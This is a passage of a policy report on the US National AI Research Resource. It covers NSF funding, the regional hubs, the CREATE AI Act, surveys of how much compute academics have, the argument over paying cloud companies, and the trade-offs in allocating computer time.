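The award does not pay for the computers that researchers will use, and NSF ruled out using it for research projects or for competitions to choose and fund new resources. The centre corresponds roughly to the Task Force's operating entity, for which the Task Force had budgeted about $60 million a year. The new award averages $7 million a year, although the gap is somewhat smaller in practice because NSF still pays separately for the teams that run the pilot. The award does not cover the much larger part of the Task Force's plan, which was $375 million a year for computing and other resources. The NAIRR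 will continue to depend on machines that agencies fund through other programmes and on company donations.

One of those machines is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large NSF project that the Texas centre leads. Bruch quotes Stanzione as expecting it to provide computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users will need. It also has to serve researchers in many other fields, so its total capacity is a poor guide to how much will be available for AI.

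### Regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

NSF's other new programme puts even more of the cost on its partners. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million for groups of universities that work with states, companies and charities. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million, each for five years, with no more than one per state or region. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

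The NSF money pays for technical staff, coordination and training. The partners must buy or rent all the computing, storage and software themselves, and applicants must show that they have these resources or are acquiring them. NSF hopes that a fairly small federal grant will bring in a larger sum from others. That could work well where a state or donor is already interested, but a region with no such backer may be unable to apply.

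Kratsios argued in NSF's announcement that regional partners could together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. The Task Force took nearly the opposite view, that the NAIRR must run mainly on federal money because its purpose was to give access to people who lacked it.

The hubs are supposed to share resources and experience with the NAIRR, and NSF presents them as support for the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched this programme in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. It aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to build AI systems for research. The San Diego centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, also described the operations centre as aligned with Genesis, since it gives other researchers access to computing and data.

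So far this link is mostly a shared aim. Neither NSF nor the San Diego centre announced a joint budget or a reserved share of Energy Department machines for NAIRR users. A reserved share would be important because the department owns the largest public research computers, and the pilot has not replaced Summit, which has closed, with a machine of similar size.

### The bills in Congress

NSF has done all this without a law establishing the NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would provide one, and the Task Force had supplied draft wording for such a law. The House Science Committee approved the first version of the bill on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

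Jay Obernolte introduced a new version of the CREATE AI Act on 26 March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists Ted Lieu among the bill's 35 sponsors, of whom 26 are Democrats and nine are Republicans. Obernolte and Lieu, who led the House task force, therefore both back a bill that their report stopped short of recommending. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists an engineers' association and a technology industry group among the bill's supporters.

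The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to the House Science Committee, members first adopted Obernolte's replacement text, which made technical changes, and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR resources work with one another. The first version of the bill had also cleared the committee but went no further. LegiScan listed no later action on the new bill as of early September.

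Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June. Its first part covers the governance of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, which is a far more contested subject than research computing. If Congress takes up the NAIRR in a package like this, the NAIRR's chances will depend largely on the dispute over frontier models. A separate bill would be easier to pass, but Congress could also overlook it more easily. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

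## The dispute over public compute

The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act with no votes against it, but the NAIRR has had determined critics outside Congress. Some doubt that most academics are short of compute. Others expect the money to end up with the companies that already dominate AI. Supporters disagree about who should get the computer time.

### Are academics short of compute?

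Academics once built most of the largest AI models and now build very few. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter of their period for training compute, academic laboratories produced about 65 percent in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. One academic-led team trained a large model of protein sequences on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, but used less than 1 percent of the compute behind the largest industry model. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

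These counts show who builds large models, but they don't prove that a lack of compute is what stops academics from building them. Besiroglu and colleagues give other reasons too: universities rarely employ the specialist engineers needed to run a large cluster, and many academics prefer less explored subjects that need less computing.

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what computing resources they had. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Most relied on their university's machines, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with them at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four GPUs and no cluster.

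The survey had only 50 respondents, at 35 institutions around the world. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited them through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with complaints about computing may have been more likely to answer. Their experiments were more encouraging. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated from test runs that better use of the chips' memory and speed would let four GPUs repeat the training in 18 days.

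However, a 2023 report led by Micah Musser at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most people working on AI did not name compute as their main constraint. CSET had surveyed them in American universities, companies and government in mid-2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results from the same survey. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

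This survey was much larger, with 410 complete and 123 partial responses, but these came from under 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 people the centre had identified.

The findings of the two surveys can both be right, partly because their questions differed. A professor with only four GPUs may need a good student more than a fifth GPU. The surveys also covered different people at different times. The Georgetown survey included roboticists and others who may never train a large model, and it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and interest in language models rose sharply.

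In the Georgetown results, academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours, which is still compatible with a large gap in computing power. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, however fast the chip is. By the specifications that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, an A100, a data-centre chip, can do more than four times as many calculations per second as an RTX 3090, a desktop card that many academics use. In papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Besiroglu and colleagues found that groups with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did.

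Researchers also adapt to the machines they have. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of an NSF-funded workshop, describes academics as resigned to whatever is feasible on those machines. A researcher who has stopped thinking about projects that need a lot of compute won't report having rejected one. Adaptation hides some of the shortage, but it also shows that plenty of good work needs little compute. One respondent to the Georgetown survey deliberately chose such projects and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

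The evidence points more to a shortage in compute-heavy research than to a general one. Gelles and colleagues found that academics who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about getting enough. Musser has argued that policy should serve the whole field rather than "a few important but anomalous language models". Calling language models anomalous was reasonable in 2022, but they are now among the field's main subjects, so the minority of researchers with a serious shortage has probably grown.

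When Gelles and colleagues asked respondents to the Georgetown survey what government could usefully provide, 325 chose grant funding and 268 chose government computing.

### Would the money go to the big cloud companies?

In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, asked the NAIRR Task Force to reconsider the whole project. They argued that for years to come only the large technology companies could supply enough computing (AI Now Institute and Data & Society, 2021). The government would have to license it from them, they said, so a programme meant to spread control over AI would pay the companies that already had that control and make researchers more dependent on their tools. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's cofounder, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research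 Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

The two groups wanted to spend the money on scholarships, fellowships and neglected areas of research, including work on AI by legal scholars, anthropologists and historians. Such work can expose harms from AI without using much compute.

The companies replied that a choice of suppliers would prevent a monopoly. In FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, Andrew Moore, then director of Google Cloud AI, said none of the large companies thought a single firm should supply academia. IBM recommended combining several kinds of provider. This reply addressed a narrower concern than AI Now's. If the suppliers were Google, Amazon and Microsoft, they would compete on price, but the money would still go to the companies that concerned the critics.

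AI Now repeated the objection after the pilot began. Sarah Myers West, its co-executive director, told Marketplace in *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that spending on the full NAIRR would probably go to the three big cloud companies and the chipmaker NVIDIA. She also noted that companies set conditions on which researchers or subjects could benefit from their free offers.

So far the pilot fits only part of this prediction. Its first 35 projects all used public machines, a university centre won the contract to run the permanent service, and the cloud companies have mostly donated computing to the pilot instead of selling it. The warning about conditions has been more accurate, since some gifts are restricted to particular subjects. Free credits can also turn researchers into lasting customers, because they build their software around one company's service and later have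 to pay for it. The subsidy argument could become much stronger if Congress funds NAIRR computing on the scale the Task Force proposed.

Free-market critics object to the NAIRR for nearly the opposite reason. They think private companies can give academics all the computing they need through cloud credits, and that government has no need to build anything. This summary comes from four Stanford opponents of the view, Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan, who did not name anyone who held it in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*

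Cloud credits have practical advantages over a government supercomputer. Cloud companies already have the machines, keep adding newer ones and charge only for use, while a new supercomputer takes about two years to build and costs much the same whether or not anyone uses it. But if companies donate the credits, they decide how much research to support and on what subjects. If the government buys them, nearly all the money goes to cloud companies, which is the outcome AI Now feared.

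### Stanford's reply and its cost estimate

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had led the campaign for a national research cloud in 2020, and one of its directors, Fei-Fei Li, sat on the NAIRR Task Force. HAI was therefore defending its own proposal. Ho and colleagues told critics of the technology companies that control over AI research was already concentrated, and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. That is a fair argument against doing nothing, but AI Now had proposed other ways to spend the money, and Ho and colleagues did not compare them with the NAIRR in their article.

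Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) is more modest about what public compute can achieve. It says the proposed cloud is not a "tool of antitrust" and accepts that private companies would be involved even if the government owned the machines, since it buys its supercomputers from a few large suppliers. It recommends starting with commercial cloud credits, which researchers could use quickly, and testing public machines as a possible long-term replacement.

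Against the free-market critics, the institute argued mainly from cost. It compared Summit with similar hardware on Amazon's cloud over five years. It assumed constant use and a 10 percent discount, which one major university had negotiated. On these assumptions the cloud would cost 7.5 times as much, so the government machine would cost a little under a seventh of the cloud price. The size of discount that Amazon would have to offer to match Summit follows directly:

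cloud list price × 0.9 = 7.5 × Summit's cost

Summit's cost = 0.12 × cloud list price

Amazon would therefore have to cut its list price by 88 percent. When the institute assumed that use fluctuated widely, the cloud was still 2.8 times as expensive.

The sevenfold figure is near the top of the range. Stanford HAI cites a Purdue University comparison in which three commercial clouds cost 2.7 to 5.5 times as much as the university's own cluster. It also cites an Indiana University comparison in which Amazon cost about 2.5 times as much. The ratio at Virginia Tech was nearly nine. Khandelwal and colleagues give newer prices: a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to own, but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. A ratio of about three is probably a safer starting point than seven.

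Stanford HAI also acknowledged that its estimate might leave out some of the costs of running Summit, which can be large. In 2021 Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million to operate all its systems, more than the $200 million that Summit itself had cost. The estimate also did not fully count data storage, an omission that favours the cloud. Compute Canada, Canada's shared research computing service, had found storage to be about 40 times as expensive in the cloud.

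Constant use is the most important assumption. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) points out that scientific computing jobs are typically short and infrequent. A scientist who needs a cluster a few times a month would waste most of the money spent on owning one. But thousands of people share a national machine, so a scheduler can keep it busy by filling one team's idle hours with another team's work.

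Keeping a machine busy means that people have to wait for it. Gil and Jha explain that AI researchers mind this more than most because their field publishes mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, so many of them want the same machines in the same weeks. Cloud companies can meet such a peak more easily, and researchers may reasonably pay extra for that. Russell Wald drew a similar conclusion in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), writing that the NAIRR might rely on cloud providers at first but should move towards federal machines over time.

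### What $30 million buys

NSF's contribution to the pilot in fiscal 2024 was $30 million. If all of it had gone on rented GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have bought this much:

$30 million ÷ $2 = 15 million GPU-hours

15 million GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 1,700 GPUs running all year

The assumed price is realistic for an older chip on a long contract. Amazon's five-year price for eight A100s works out to about $1.86 per GPU-hour.

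Fifteen million GPU-hours is a very small amount of compute for a leading AI company. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a training cluster in Memphis with about 100,000 GPUs, enough to supply that amount in just over six days. Companies have since built much larger clusters. The gap keeps growing because the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer.

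The pilot's resources considerably exceed its cash budget, though, because it has also had donations from companies and time on computers that NSF and the Energy Department had already paid for. Summit alone had about sixteen times as many GPUs as $30 million would rent for a year, although the pilot got only some of its time. Marketplace gave the pilot's budget as $140 million, without explaining what that included. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 8,000 GPUs for a year, less than a tenth of the number in the original Memphis cluster.

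### Many small projects or a few large ones

The House task force recognised that a shared resource can support either many small projects or a few on the scale of frontier models. The same 15 million GPU-hours illustrate how stark this choice is.

| Teams | GPU-hours for each team | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 16,700 | Training a language model with 7 billion parameters once |
| 6 | 2.5 million | A problem on the scale of GPT-3, by the NAIRR Task Force's 2021-era assumptions |
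| 1 | 15 million | Six days' work for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs |

The estimate for 900 teams uses Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that eight A100s could train the largest Pythia model they tested in 77 days. That much computing would be a big improvement for someone who can use four GPUs for a few days, and it would cover most of what academics now do with GPUs, such as adapting existing models, analysing them and training small ones. Gil and Jha found that many academic AI projects need a small or medium amount of computing and relatively few need a great deal. A programme whose main aim is to help as many researchers as possible should therefore spread its hours widely.

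Larger allocations allow researchers to check why a model works. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments require training several models that differ in only one respect, so they can take several times as much compute as training a single model.

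Independent research on AI safety needs both small and large projects. A small team can test a company's published model for dangerous behaviour and study its internal workings. But to find out whether a particular kind of training data causes the behaviour, the team may have to train large models with and without that data. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to this kind of work, along with other subjects that companies tend to neglect, such as models for rare languages and neglected tropical diseases. Public computing also lets researchers criticise a company's model without depending on that company for computing credits.

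However, more GPUs won't let outsiders examine a model that its developer keeps private, so Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend independent audits and controlled access for selected researchers. For studying the newest frontier models, such access may be more useful than any amount of computing that the NAIRR could plausibly offer.

Stanford HAI proposed a compromise on allocation, with a basic amount of computing time for every eligible professor and a competition for those who need more. Compute Canada already worked this way. All faculty members who could lead research projects got basic access, and about 15 percent of them won larger amounts. In 2021, 80 volunteer reviewers took about five months to judge some 650 applications. Reviewing every small request this way would take a lot of scientists' time, and the people best able to judge the requests often need the machines themselves.

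Competitions also put exploratory research at a disadvantage because, as Gil and Jha note, applicants must usually describe what they will do and what they expect to find. CSET's survey found that the heaviest users of compute are the keenest to get more, so CSET warned that providing it on a large scale could widen existing inequalities in its use.

### Who gets the computer time

Earlier national programmes have mostly served the universities that do the most research. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top category in the standard American classification of research activity, made up about 71 percent of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

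This doesn't show that the programmes treated other universities unfairly, because R1 universities also do most American academic research. On these figures, the average R1 user also got only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so most of the difference in computing time came from the number of users. Persuading more researchers at smaller institutions to apply would therefore widen access more than giving bigger allocations to existing users there.

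Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers did not know about the national machines, and that others were uncomfortable competing for time or unwilling to learn a new system. Allen and Taufer stress the work of applying, which is hardest for people with heavy teaching loads and no staff to help with proposals. XSEDE, NSF's main computing programme for most of the period, already had a quick route for small requests and more than 700 volunteers and staff helping users at over 300 institutions. R1 users still dominated, so another simple application form is unlikely to change the pattern by itself.

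All these figures predate the NAIRR pilot, which may have done better. The pilot has supported teams and educators in all 50 states, but that is weak evidence of improvement, since almost every state has an R1 university. It would be far more informative to know what share of applicants came from outside the R1 group and what share of computing time they received. The new operations centre could publish both figures from its own records.
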